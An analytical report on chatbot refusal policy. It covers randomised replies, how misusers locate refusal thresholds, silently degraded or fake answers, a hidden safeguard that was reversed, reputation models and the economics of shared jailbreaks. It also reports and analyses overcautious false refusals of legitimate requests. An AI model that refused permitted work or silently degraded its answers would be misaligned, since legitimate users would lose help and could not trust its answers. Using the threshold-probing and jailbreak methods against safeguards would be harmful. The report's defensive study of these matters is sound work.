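Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's Safety Game, which mixes candidate replies under a limit on expected risk, makes the most careful case for leaving a reply to chance. One candidate is a safe refusal, and the method scores how much more helpful and how much riskier each of the others is. With π for the probability of reply *i*, *M* for its added helpfulness, Δ for its added risk and *T* for the limit, the problem is:

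maximise Σ π*ᵢMᵢ* subject to Σ π*ᵢ*Δ*ᵢ* ≤ *T*.

Here is an illustration with a limit of 0.05:

| Reply | Added helpfulness | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0.20 |
| General explanation | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Always giving the full answer would exceed the risk limit. The general explanation uses less than half of that limit. The best policy is to give the full answer one time in six and the general explanation otherwise, which brings expected risk exactly to the limit and raises expected helpfulness from 0.4 to 0.5.

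Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared their rule, the Safety Game, with a simpler one that discards every reply above some risk score and picks the most helpful of the rest. Both rules chose from the same 16 replies to each of 440 unsafe instructions, using the same risk scores from a separate safety classifier. The Safety Game chose a reply that human reviewers had judged safe for 419 instructions, compared with 338 for the best version of the simpler rule. The researchers attribute the difference to the limit on total risk, which lets the method consider a borderline reply instead of discarding it. When a small model scored the replies itself, the Safety Game did worse than every alternative on this test, so the method depends on good risk scores.

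The risk limit applies to a single reply, so repeated requests can push the risk above it. In the illustration, a user who asks ten times, with a new draw each time, has an 84% chance of getting the full answer at least once. If the risk depends on the best answer the user gets, it rises from 0.05 to about 0.17, more than three times the limit. A provider would have to apply the limit to the whole session, allowing less risk per reply, or keep the same draw when a user asks again.

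In a footnote, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest fixing the random seed, the starting number that determines the draw, or always giving the most probable reply. They suggest this to make the results reproducible, but it would also stop a user from gaining by resending the same prompt. In the illustration, the most probable reply is the general explanation, which is safe however often the user asks. But the most probable reply isn't always safe. If the only choices were the full answer and a refusal, and the risk limit were 0.12, the best mix would give the full answer 60% of the time. Always giving the most probable reply would then mean always giving the full answer, with a risk of 0.20.

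A reworded prompt can still lead to new candidates, new scores and a new draw. Under repetition, the random draw adds little, but the comparison with a safe refusal is still useful. So is a limit on total risk, if the provider applies it to everything a user has received.

### Finding the limit

Random replies might still be useful if they kept misusers from learning where the policy's limit lies. In the simplest case, the limit is a single threshold on a scale of how detailed a request is, and the provider answers everything below it and refuses everything above it. A user who always asks at the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range with each reply. Ten replies narrow it by a factor of 2¹⁰, to less than a thousandth of its original size.

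Now suppose the provider deliberately gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, answering some requests it should refuse and refusing some it should answer. (Deliberately false content in an answer is a different measure.) Information theory gives the cost of this noise to the user. A reliable yes-or-no reply carries one bit of information. If each reply has an independent probability *e* of being wrong, it carries

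1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*)

bits. For *e* = 0.2, this is about 0.28. Locating the threshold to one part in a thousand takes about 10 bits, so the user needs roughly 36 replies. This is what an ideal search would need, and a real one would take somewhat longer.

| Wrong verdicts | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 20% | 36 |
| 30% | 84 |
| 40% | 343 |

Noise delays learning but doesn't prevent it unless the replies are completely random. With 20% of verdicts wrong, the provider in the running example would also earn less from a single request per user, about 3,020 instead of 8,405. It would refuse 1,881 more legitimate users and answer 19 of the flagged misusers, who would then not need to find the threshold.

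The provider could randomly refuse some acceptable requests and never answer anything above the limit. This avoids helping misusers by accident, but it slows them down even less. An answer would prove that the request was below the limit, and if 20% of acceptable requests were refused, the user would need only about 16 replies.

Limiting the number of refusals slows the search for the threshold more than the noise does. If the third refusal ends the session, the user can risk only two and has to approach the threshold from below in steps. Finding it to one part in a thousand then takes up to 45 requests, even though every verdict is correct. Unlike noise, the limit doesn't require the provider to give wrong verdicts on purpose, but it works only if the user can't start again with a clean record.

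Real policies are more complicated than one threshold. Whether the chatbot refuses can depend on the subject, the amount of detail, the wording and the earlier conversation, so working out the whole policy would take far more than ten replies. But a misuser needs only one way to get the answer they want, and an irregular policy may have more gaps than a simple one.

### Rules that people can follow

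Obscuring the limit also makes it harder for legitimate users to stay within it. Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes them by when the law's content is decided. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers decide in advance what it prohibits, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was excessive.

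Rules take more work to write than standards but less work to apply and predict. Kaplow therefore argues that rules tend to be better for conduct that occurs often, since the effort of writing a rule is worthwhile if many people can use it. By this argument, a provider that gets thousands of similar questions about medicine doses should have a rule for them. An unusual request that combines several sensitive subjects may need a standard, because nobody can write a sensible rule for every combination.

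Precise rules let people go right up to the line or find a harmful act that the rule doesn't mention. Vague standards discourage some of this, but they also discourage harmless behaviour close to the line. A cautious pharmacist might not ask about a dangerous drug interaction if nobody can tell which questions lead to warnings.

In the running example, suppose the provider publishes a clear rule, and half of the 495 legitimate users it would have refused can now leave out the offending detail and get a useful answer. The provider gains about 248 if those answers are worth as much to the users as answers to their original requests. Each successful misuse does 200 of harm, so the provider still comes out ahead if the rule helps one more misuser succeed, but not if it helps two. If misuse did a tenth as much harm, publishing the rule would be worthwhile unless it helped more than 12 misusers.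 A provider should therefore be most open about rules for moderately sensitive subjects, where honest misunderstandings make up a larger part of the problem.

A provider can be predictable without publishing every detail. It can explain which kinds of help it refuses without revealing the filter's exact threshold, just as it can announce its review rate without saying which account it will review next. It can also apply an unpublished threshold consistently, so that legitimate users who have learned what works can rely on it later. Legitimate users are worst off when the chatbot applies a published rule erratically, because following the rule then doesn't protect them from a refusal.

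### How consistent chatbots are

Chatbot refusals are already somewhat random, though providers don't seem to have planned most of this. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects word choice. An AI judge assessed the replies, and its verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model tested. At temperature zero, the verdict still changed for 5% to 12%. Part of this variation came from the judge, which sometimes gave different verdicts on similar text.

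A change of verdict here can be as small as moving from a refusal to a partial answer, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of harmful prompts would eventually get full answers. In a closer look at one model, Larsen found that verdicts were least stable for requests involving copyrighted text and most stable for those about self-harm. This suggests that models' verdicts are least stable where the policy is unclear.

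For legitimate users, it matters more whether false refusals go away when they ask again. In August 2026, Jordan took harmless prompts that a model had refused once and sent each one four more times in new conversations (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 refused some of the four repeats and answered others for 10.1% of the prompts, compared with 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most false refusals therefore seem to be stable, and resending the same prompt would help only a minority of these users.

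The exact shares are very uncertain. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 1.1% to 29.1% under other reasonable ways of judging borderline replies, and Jordan warns against ranking the models by these shares. The count also leaves out prompts that a model refused once and then answered all four times, although that is inconsistent too. It covers only refusals that the model wrote itself. In Jordan's first pass through 7,664 prompts, about half of Opus 5's refusals came from a filter that blocked the request.

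Whether a model refuses can depend more on the interface than on chance. In a test that asked models to rate an ethnonationalist pseudoscientific claim, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web and in none through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat, tested only through its API, refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in another. The test used only one prompt, but the Claude result is too consistent to be chance, and it suggests that users may face different policies on a provider's different interfaces.

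A new model version can suddenly change the policy. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on legitimate requests about biological research. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of them, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these benign requests but only 51.9% of a more sensitive set, so a researcher who carefully chose the more innocent question could be more likely to be refused. These models are no longer the newest, but the jump between the two Opus versions shows how quickly a user's knowledge of the limit can go out of date.

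What a chatbot refuses sometimes changes without a new version or an announcement. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues, in rounds about two weeks apart. The table shows the average share of pages each model refused to repeat, and the share it refused in some rounds but repeated in others.

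| Model | Refused on average | Refused in some rounds only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 1.99% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 0.22% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 0.10% |

DeepSeek was by far the most consistent, especially in refusing material on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Consistency makes a policy predictable but not necessarily good. Many of GPT-4.1's refusals also had little to do with safety, since text length was a stated reason for about 70% of them.

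Dai and colleagues also saw sudden shifts. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages related to Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's showed no such rise. In early September, both models began refusing more pages about abortion. To check whether this was chance, the researchers sent GPT-4.1 some of the pages another 100 times. It refused a page on the history of abortion every time, but never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, though it hadn't refused that page in the regular rounds.

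That last page shows why one test per round isn't enough. If a model refuses a page 75% of the time, the page will look consistent across three rounds about 44% of the time. A single change between rounds can also be due to chance instead of a new policy. The repeated tests make it more likely that the treatment of abortion really changed, as the researchers conclude, but they can't show whether OpenAI intended the change.

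A user who wants to know a chatbot's rules might ask it. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) tested how reliable the answers would be. Mittal collected four models' descriptions of their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request and checked the models' behaviour against them. A score of 1 means a model always did what its stated rule implied.

| Model | Consistency with its own rules | Categories with no testable rule |
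|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 | 0 |

In most mismatches, a model answered a request it had said it would always refuse. DeepSeek, for example, said it would never help with religious proselytising but did so in every test of that rule. All four models stated the same type of rule, such as an absolute ban or a ban with exceptions, in only five of the 45 categories.

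The scores probably overstate the contrast between the models. The score for o4-mini leaves out the 13 categories in which its answers contained no clear rule. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the models tested, also sorted the rules into types. All four models are old, and newer ones may produce more accurate descriptions of their policies. But a chatbot generates these descriptions like any other reply, so they may not match the model's training or the filter's settings. Providers that want legitimate users to follow their rules should publish the rules outside the chatbot and test its behaviour against that text.

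## What a refusal tells the user

Users learn most about a provider's policy from the replies they get, whatever rules it publishes. A refusal gives them some idea of why the request was refused. Legitimate users need that information to decide whether to reword the request, apply for verified access or ask someone else, but misusers can use it to plan their next attempt.

The provider has at least five ways to reply to a flagged request:

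| Reply | What a legitimate user learns | What a misuser learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | That the request failed, but not why | The same |
| Explained refusal | What to change or where to apply | Which safeguard to get around |
| Notified switch to a weaker model | Why the answer may be worse | That the filter fired |
| Silently degraded answer | Nothing, and may blame the model or themselves | Nothing, unless they test the answer |
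| Deliberately false answer | Something untrue | Something untrue, unless they test the answer |

After a bare refusal, users have to guess whether the subject, the wording or something else was the problem. Anthropic explains on its help page for Fable 5 that its filters check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory of earlier chats. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. Someone who doesn't know this may keep rewording a harmless question when an attached file caused the refusal.

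An explanation can help legitimate users without helping misusers much. Anthropic's API returns the name of the filter that blocked a request, according to the company's developer guide. Fable 5 has four such filters, so the name carries at most two bits of information. It usually carries far less, because someone whose request about a virus was blocked can guess that the biology filter blocked it. Identifying the exact sentence that triggered the filter would help both types of user much more.

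When a chatbot switches a flagged request to a weaker model and tells the user, legitimate users also get most of the help they wanted. In Anthropic's apps, a label shows which model answered, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. But a misuser learns as much about the filter's limit from the notice as from a refusal.

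### How models word their refusals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified the replies of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts. In 77% of cases, the model sent a message that didn't do what the user asked. Of these refusals, 90% were explicit, and in the other 10% the user had to infer that the model was refusing. The models gave these reasons:

| Reason | Share of refusals |
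|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
| The provider's rules | 6% |
| The model isn't able to do it | 1% |

Users who are given an ethical reason for a refusal learn that the chatbot treats the request as unethical, but not where the limit is or whether another wording would work. They could learn more from a reference to the provider's rules, but few refusals contained one. Refusals also seldom cited inability, which is reassuring, because a false claim of inability would mislead legitimate users about what the chatbot can do.

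Only 3% of refusals began with an explanation, though most of the others gave a reason during or after the refusal. The 3% figure is uncertain because the AI judge that labelled the replies agreed only moderately with human annotators on this feature. A second AI judge missed both examples that the humans had found in a test set.

Bare refusals, which users like least, seem to be becoming less common. In one study, they made up 92% of refusals by GPT-4o, an older model, while 92% of refusals by the newer Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason. In 55% of refusals the model offered to help with something else, and in 39% it provided an alternative. But the study used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how models explain false refusals. A legitimate user who gets one of these needs to know what went wrong, and being told that the request was unethical is unhelpful and insulting.

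### Revealing part of the reason

A provider can also explain some refusals and stay vague about others. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed how someone can influence a fully rational audience by committing in advance to reveal only part of the truth. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

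If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of all defendants, exactly half of whom are guilty, and the judge convicts all of them. She does this even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, because convicting is still a best response to what she has learned.

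Suppose 30% of refusals are firm, meaning no rewording will work, and the other 70% depend on the wording, so a reworded request will succeed. Suppose also that users value an answer at twice the effort of rewording. They will then give up only if the refusal is at least 50% likely to be firm.

| What the provider reveals | Share of refusals after which users give up |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Whether each refusal is firm | 30% |
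| A vague notice after all firm refusals and three sevenths of the others, and advice to reword after the rest | 60% |

In the running example, the filter flags 495 legitimate users and 95 misusers. On average, the vague notice stops 28.5 more misusers than a full explanation would, which prevents a loss of 5,700, but it also discourages 148.5 legitimate users who could have got an answer by rewording. The provider still gains overall because misuse does so much harm.

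The misusers who matter most are much harder to discourage. Someone who values an answer at a hundred times the effort of rewording gives up only if the refusal is at least 99% likely to be firm. This leaves the provider almost no room to be vague, so even the best notice only raises the share of refusals after which such people give up from 30% to 30.3%. Vagueness works mainly on people who don't care much about the answer, and many of them are legitimate users.

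The provider also has to keep to its rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't hide or distort the result of the investigation. A provider that decided case by case would want to send the vague notice after every refusal, and users who realised this would learn nothing from the notice and start rewording again. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* extends the theory to senders who keep to their announced rule only some of the time.

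Suppose the provider in the refusal example sends the vague notice whenever it breaks its rule. If it keeps the rule at least 57% of the time, it can still get users to give up after 60% of refusals by adopting a more candid rule to make up for the breaches. Below 57%, the notice no longer persuades any user to give up. Software can make the rule easy to keep by attaching the notices automatically, but users also have to know what the rule is.

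### The hidden safeguard on Fable 5

Users can tell from even a vague notice that something has happened. In June 2026, Anthropic released a safeguard that was meant to work without users noticing.

Anthropic's 9 June launch post for Fable 5 covers three kinds of flagged request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). It says that Opus 4.8 will answer these requests instead and that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs". The current version of the post doesn't mention a fourth safeguard, against help with building advanced AI models.

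Anthropic disclosed that safeguard in the model's system card, which Fortune put at 319 pages. The card no longer contains the original wording, but Willison copied some of it the next day. It described measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests such as designing the systems that train large models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi quotes the next lines, where Anthropic said that users would not see these safeguards and that no other model would take over. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal processing. Anyone who read the card could learn that the safeguard existed, but not whether it had affected their own answers.

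Many users objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy on 11 June. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that flagged requests of this kind now trigger a switch to an Opus model, as in the other categories. It also confirms that the first version changed the model's capabilities while it was running. In the statement that Willison reproduced, the company promised that users would see every switch and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* had called the filters that notify users frustrating but acceptable, and the hidden safeguard the damaging part. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

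Anthropic hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one. It could also aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. This argument has some merit. A misuser who gets no notice has to judge from the quality of each answer whether the safeguard acted, so the provider gets the benefit of noise without making random decisions. If the misuser judges correctly 80% of the time, finding a simple threshold takes about 36 replies instead of 10, by the earlier arithmetic for noisy replies.

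However, the misusers in this case were unusually well placed to notice. A company building its own AI model can run the code it receives or give the same task to several chatbots and compare the results. A student working alone is more likely to accept a poor answer as the best the model can do. The safeguard could therefore have fooled wrongly flagged students more often than the companies it was meant to stop.

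A narrow filter can also do more harm than a broad one if each mistake is worse. Suppose a legitimate user loses half the value of a good answer when the switch is visible, but twice the full value when the answer is silently degraded, because they waste a day on bad code. The hidden safeguard is then better for legitimate users only if it wrongly flags fewer than a quarter as many of them as the visible one does.

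Silent degradation also makes users suspicious of answers that the provider did not degrade. If 10% of ordinary answers on a subject are poor and the provider deliberately degrades 1% of all answers, a user who gets a poor answer has about a 9% chance of being a target. For every user whose answer the provider degraded, about ten others have an equally poor answer and the same reason to be suspicious.

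Making the safeguard visible also had a drawback. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while the company refined its filters. By September, however, AI development was among the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates, according to Anthropic's help page. The page gives no figures, but this suggests that a visible safeguard can be fairly precise once the provider has had time to refine it. Users had little chance to compare the two versions directly, because Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June over a separate dispute, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts.

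### Sending attackers to the wrong place

A provider could go further and give flagged users false answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, argue that this could remove one of the attacker's main advantages. In their game, an attacker hides a harmful aim behind one of many disguises. The defender divides a limited amount of effort among all the combinations of aim and disguise. Putting an amount *r* into a combination gives the defender a probability *r* of stopping it, up to 1.

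The attacker knows where the defence is weakest and attacks there. If the defender guards nine disguises perfectly and ignores the tenth, the attacker uses the tenth and always succeeds. The defender therefore has to spread its effort evenly over all the disguises for an aim. With a budget *c*, a number of disguises *S*, and a probability *p*₁ for the most common aim, the attacker's chance of success in equilibrium is

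1 − (*c*/*S*) × *p*₁.

Suppose there are ten disguises, the defender has a budget of 2, and attackers have three possible aims with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The defender does best to put the whole budget on the most common aim, with 0.2 on each disguise. This stops a fifth of the attacks with that aim and none of the others, so attackers succeed 90% of the time. If attackers can combine the disguises in pairs, the defender has 45 combinations to guard for each aim, and attackers succeed about 98% of the time.

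Suppose the defender makes one disguise look like the weak point by accepting requests that use it and returning harmless, uninformative replies. If every attacker is deceived, the defender has to guard only that disguise. For a whole-number budget *c*, the attacker's chance of success becomes 1 minus the combined probability of the *c* most common aims. In the example, the defender can spend 1 on each of the two most common aims and stop every attack with those aims. Attackers then succeed 20% of the time, however many disguises exist. Without deception, the defender would need a budget of 20 to do as well.

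The gap between 90% and 20% depends partly on the assumption that guarding against one disguise gives no protection against the others. Wu and colleagues call this the conservative case, and their general model lets protection carry over. If effort spent on one disguise gives half as much protection against each of the other nine, an honest defender in the example can reduce the attackers' success to 47%. Deception therefore helps less when a filter generalises well.

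Wu and colleagues also tested their defence on six models, the newest of which were GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. They measured the share of attempts that got past a filter and gave the attacker at least some help. The defence cut this share by 40% to 71%, depending on the model and the set of prompts. On one set, the share fell from 52% to about 31% for GPT-4 and from 48% to about 19% for GPT-4.1.

But in this experiment, the researchers forced the attacker to use the disguises that each model already resisted best, rather than deceiving it into choosing them. The results therefore show how much an attacker would lose by believing a false signal, but not whether it would believe one.

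### When attackers expect a trick

The misled attacker in Wu and colleagues' game takes the signal at face value, unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and takes that into account. An attacker who knew that the provider planted false weak points could avoid whichever disguise looked easiest. In the example, the defender has left all the other disguises unguarded, so this attacker would always succeed.

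Deception can still work if it fools enough attackers. If a share *b* of them believe the signal and the rest avoid the false weak point, their average success rate is 0.2*b* + (1 − *b*). This is lower than the 90% they achieve against the honest defender if more than 12.5% of them believe the signal. If protection carries over to other disguises as above, about a third have to believe it. However, the attackers who don't believe it are probably more skilled, and they may also be the ones who could do the most harm with an answer.

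A suspicious attacker can also test the chatbot with questions they know the answers to, or compare its answers with those of other chatbots. How easily they can check an answer depends on the subject. Someone can run a piece of code in a minute, but a chemical procedure might take weeks to try.

When answers are hard to check, the best argument for giving fake ones is that they waste a misuser's time. After a refusal, the misuser knows immediately that the attempt failed. Suppose a misuser values a real answer at 100 times the effort of one attempt, and each attempt has a 5% chance of getting one. If every failed attempt ends in a refusal, an attempt is worth five times its effort on average, so the misuser keeps trying. If every failed attempt instead produces a convincing fake, the misuser has to test each answer, and trying is no longer worthwhile if a test takes more than four times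 the effort of an attempt.

Fakes also make real answers less useful to misusers. In the running example, 95 of the 100 misusers would get a fake and five would get a real answer, so a misuser who couldn't check would have only a 5% chance of having a real one. These advantages are substantial in theory, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure how long a fake answer keeps an attacker busy.

### False answers to legitimate users

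The game that Wu and colleagues analyse has no legitimate users, so fake answers do no harm in it. But in the running example, the filter flags more than five legitimate users for every misuser, and a provider that gave fake answers to everyone it flagged would mislead 495 legitimate users.

This could be worthwhile if it earns the provider more than refusing flagged requests and letting everyone try up to three times, which earns about 7,046. If the provider used fakes instead, and everyone who got one believed it and stopped asking, only five misusers would get a real answer. The provider would earn 8,405, minus the harm the fakes do to the 495 legitimate users. The table shows how much harm a fake can do to each of these users, as a multiple of the value of a correct answer, before refusing becomes the better policy.

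| Misusers who recognise a fake and keep trying | Most harm a fake can do to a legitimate user |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Half | 0.9 |
| All | Refusing is better even if fakes do no harm |

A false answer about a medicine dose could easily harm a user more than 2.7 times as much as a correct one would help. If half the misusers recognize the false answers, the policy fails even when a false answer harms a legitimate user only as much as a correct one would have helped.

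Legitimate users who know about the policy also have to allow for fake answers, which would make up about 5% of the answers they get to borderline questions. The share would be 26% for chemists whose questions set off the filter as often as the hard ones in Anthropic's earlier test. If all 9,900 legitimate users checked their answers, and the effort for each user was worth a tenth of a correct answer, they would lose 990 points in total. That is nearly three quarters of the 1,359 points by which fake answers would beat refusals if every misuser believed them and they didn't harm legitimate users.

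The provider could try to avoid this loss of trust by keeping the policy secret. But the hidden safeguard on Fable 5 lasted only two days after Anthropic disclosed it, and users would probably react worse to false answers they discovered themselves.

False answers would be easiest to defend if the provider gave them only to users who are very likely to be misusers, such as those whose first three requests in a session are all flagged, because this would mislead far fewer legitimate users. But after three refusals, these users would have good reason to distrust a sudden answer. To make the false answers believable, the provider would have to start giving them at the first flag, when most flagged users are legitimate.

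## Reputation, shared discoveries and patches

So far, this report has assumed that each user learns about the policy only from their own attempts. In practice, people also post refusals, trade prompts and read the news, so a reply to one user changes what many others expect. This can help the provider, because a public record of refusals discourages people who haven't tried yet, but it can also hurt, because thousands of people can use one person's discovery.

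### A reputation for holding firm

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a player who meets a long series of opponents, each of whom plays only once but knows how the earlier rounds went.

Suppose users arrive one at a time, and each either tries once to get a forbidden answer or stays away. At first, they think there is a 1% chance that the provider never gives in, and otherwise they expect it to decide case by case. A user who values the answer at ten times the effort of an attempt will try unless a refusal seems at least 90% likely. If that attempt is refused, Bayes' rule implies that everyone watching raises their belief that the provider never gives in by at least a ninth of its current value. That belief starts at 1% and can't exceed 100%, so a provider that always refuses will face at most 43 such attempts, however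 long the game lasts.

In *Lecture 9* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) derives the general limit as log *μ* / log *q*, where *μ* is the initial belief that the provider never gives in and *q* is the chance of refusal that keeps users away.

| Value of the answer, in attempts | Chance of refusal that deters | Most attempts the provider will face |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 6 |
| 10 | 90% | 43 |
| 100 | 99% | 458 |

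The provider only has to act as if it can't give in, and to do so for long enough, which takes patience. With a discount factor of 0.9 per attempt, the first 43 rounds account for about 99% of the game's total value, so the reputation comes too late to be worth much. With a factor of 0.999, they account for about 4%. A popular chatbot receives so many attempts that 0.999 is more realistic.

A reputation can't make people believe a filter is better than it is. If the filter misses 5% of misusers' requests, years of strictness will only convince users that an attempt has a 5% chance of success. Anyone who values the answer at more than 20 times the effort will still try.

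### When the record is noisy

A filter that makes mistakes also makes the provider's policy harder to observe. A leaked answer may mean that the provider has relaxed its policy, or only that the filter missed a request. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, showed that under such conditions a player can't permanently maintain a reputation for behaviour it would rather stop once others expect it. Refusing every flagged request is such behaviour, because once the misusers have left, all the remaining flags are false and the provider would rather answer.

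Suppose 5% of attempts succeed under a strict policy and 10% under a relaxed one. If users think the two policies are equally likely, one reported success lowers their belief that the policy is strict from 50% to 33%. If they are already 99.9% sure that it is strict, the same report lowers their belief only to 99.8%. A trusted provider can therefore relax its policy for a while and please its legitimate users at almost no risk to its reputation. But it will be tempted to do this repeatedly, and users eventually notice.

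This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which concerns the provider's total payoff. If the provider discounts the future at all, that payoff depends mostly on the earlier rounds, while Cripps and colleagues describe what happens eventually.

Wolitzky covers two ways reputation can continue to matter. In one, there is always a small chance that the player's type has changed, so opponents never become certain and the player has to keep proving itself. New models and new managers could keep a chatbot's users uncertain in the same way. In the other, opponents remember only the recent past, so the player behaves well until its record is clean, exploits the trust this earns, and then has to rebuild it. A provider might likewise tighten its policy after each scandal and loosen it once users forget.

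### Honest providers that refuse too much

Concern for reputation can also make a provider behave worse. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a service that loses all its value because the provider cares about its reputation. *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains the model with a car mechanic. Half the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine. Most mechanics are honest and want what the motorist wants, but a dishonest one replaces every engine. Motorists can see a mechanic's past repairs, but not what those cars needed.

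Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to an honest mechanic and the wrong one −2. The mechanic has, by chance, replaced so many engines that one more will convince motorists to stay away. The next car needs a new engine. Replacing it earns the mechanic 1 and ends their career. A useless tune-up loses 2 but proves that they are honest, since a dishonest mechanic would never do one. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later rounds are worth 9, so the tune-up is worth 7 overall and the mechanic chooses it.

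Motorists foresee this and don't hire the mechanic at that point. But then the previous engine replacement becomes the one that would end the mechanic's career, so motorists don't hire the mechanic then either. Repeating this reasoning backwards shows that nobody hires the mechanic at all, even if dishonest mechanics are very rare. With these payoffs, this happens whenever the discount factor is above 0.75, provided that motorists would always hire a mechanic they knew to be honest.

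A chatbot provider that answers an alarming request is like a mechanic who replaces the engine, and one that refuses is like a mechanic who does a tune-up. People who see a screenshot of the answer can't tell whether a nurse or a poisoner asked for it, so a responsible provider may refuse the nurse to show that it isn't reckless.

The collapse at the end of the story fits chatbots less well. The motorists who judge the mechanic also suffer from the wrong repairs. With chatbots, journalists and officials do much of the judging, while legitimate users suffer from the false refusals, so the provider can keep refusing too much without losing the people it wants to impress. Users also have other reasons to stay, because most requests aren't borderline. The story therefore gives a reason to expect lasting overcaution on sensitive subjects, but not the end of the service.

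Legitimate users can also publish the false refusals they receive, so refusing is riskier for a provider's image than a tune-up is for a mechanic's. Ely and Välimäki found that the loss can be avoided if all parties have long-run objectives, and a subscriber has more of a long-run interest than a passing motorist. Another remedy is evidence of good judgement. With the payoffs above, motorists would always hire a mechanic if they thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that the mechanic always does the right repair, regardless of appearances. Independent tests that count false refusals as well as harmful answers could give the public similar confidence in a provider.

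It is hard to tell how many false refusals come from a provider's concern for its image. Anthropic says it deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably benign, because a wide safety margin lets fewer harmful ones through, but a provider worried mainly about its image would do the same.

### What a shared jailbreak is worth

Even with a bad reputation among misusers, a provider can make jailbreaks unprofitable by fixing them quickly. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes $700 of effort (three and a half hours at the earlier rate of $200 an hour) and each use is worth $5. The search is then profitable only after 140 uses.

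The number of times people use a jailbreak depends on how soon the provider notices it and how long a patch takes. Suppose the provider notices 2% of uses, so people use the jailbreak 50 times on average before it is noticed. The table shows the jailbreak's total value to everyone who uses it.

| Uses per day | Patch takes 1 day | Patch takes 7 days | Patch takes 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $255 | $285 | $340 |
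| 10 | $300 | $600 | $1,150 |
| 100 | $750 | $3,750 | $9,250 |

Someone who keeps the jailbreak private and uses it once a day never recovers the $700 spent finding it. At ten uses a day, the search pays only if the patch takes more than nine days. Sharing the jailbreak doesn't change the average number of uses before the provider notices it, because heavier use gets it noticed sooner, but it multiplies the uses between then and the patch. At 100 uses a day, the provider has less than a day to patch it before the search pays off.

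The discoverer of a jailbreak doesn't necessarily receive this value. Someone who posts a jailbreak for free gains only from using it themselves and perhaps from some admiration, so sharing can raise the harm without making the search for jailbreaks more profitable. Selling access brings in money but requires finding buyers, and each buyer may leak or report the jailbreak.

Data on how long shared jailbreaks last are scarce and old. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *"Do Anything Now"*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The oldest of the five most effective ones had been online for more than 240 days. At ten uses a day, 240 days gives 2,400 uses, about 17 times the number needed to make the search in the example worthwhile. But the chatbots of 2023 had much weaker safeguards, and a prompt can stay online long after it stops working.

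In June 2026, Anthropic took a little over two weeks to release a filter against one reported jailbreak. It has since promised to begin preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

Anthropic is also drafting a common scale of severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its four criteria correspond closely to the quantities in this calculation:

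| Criterion | What it measures | Part of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
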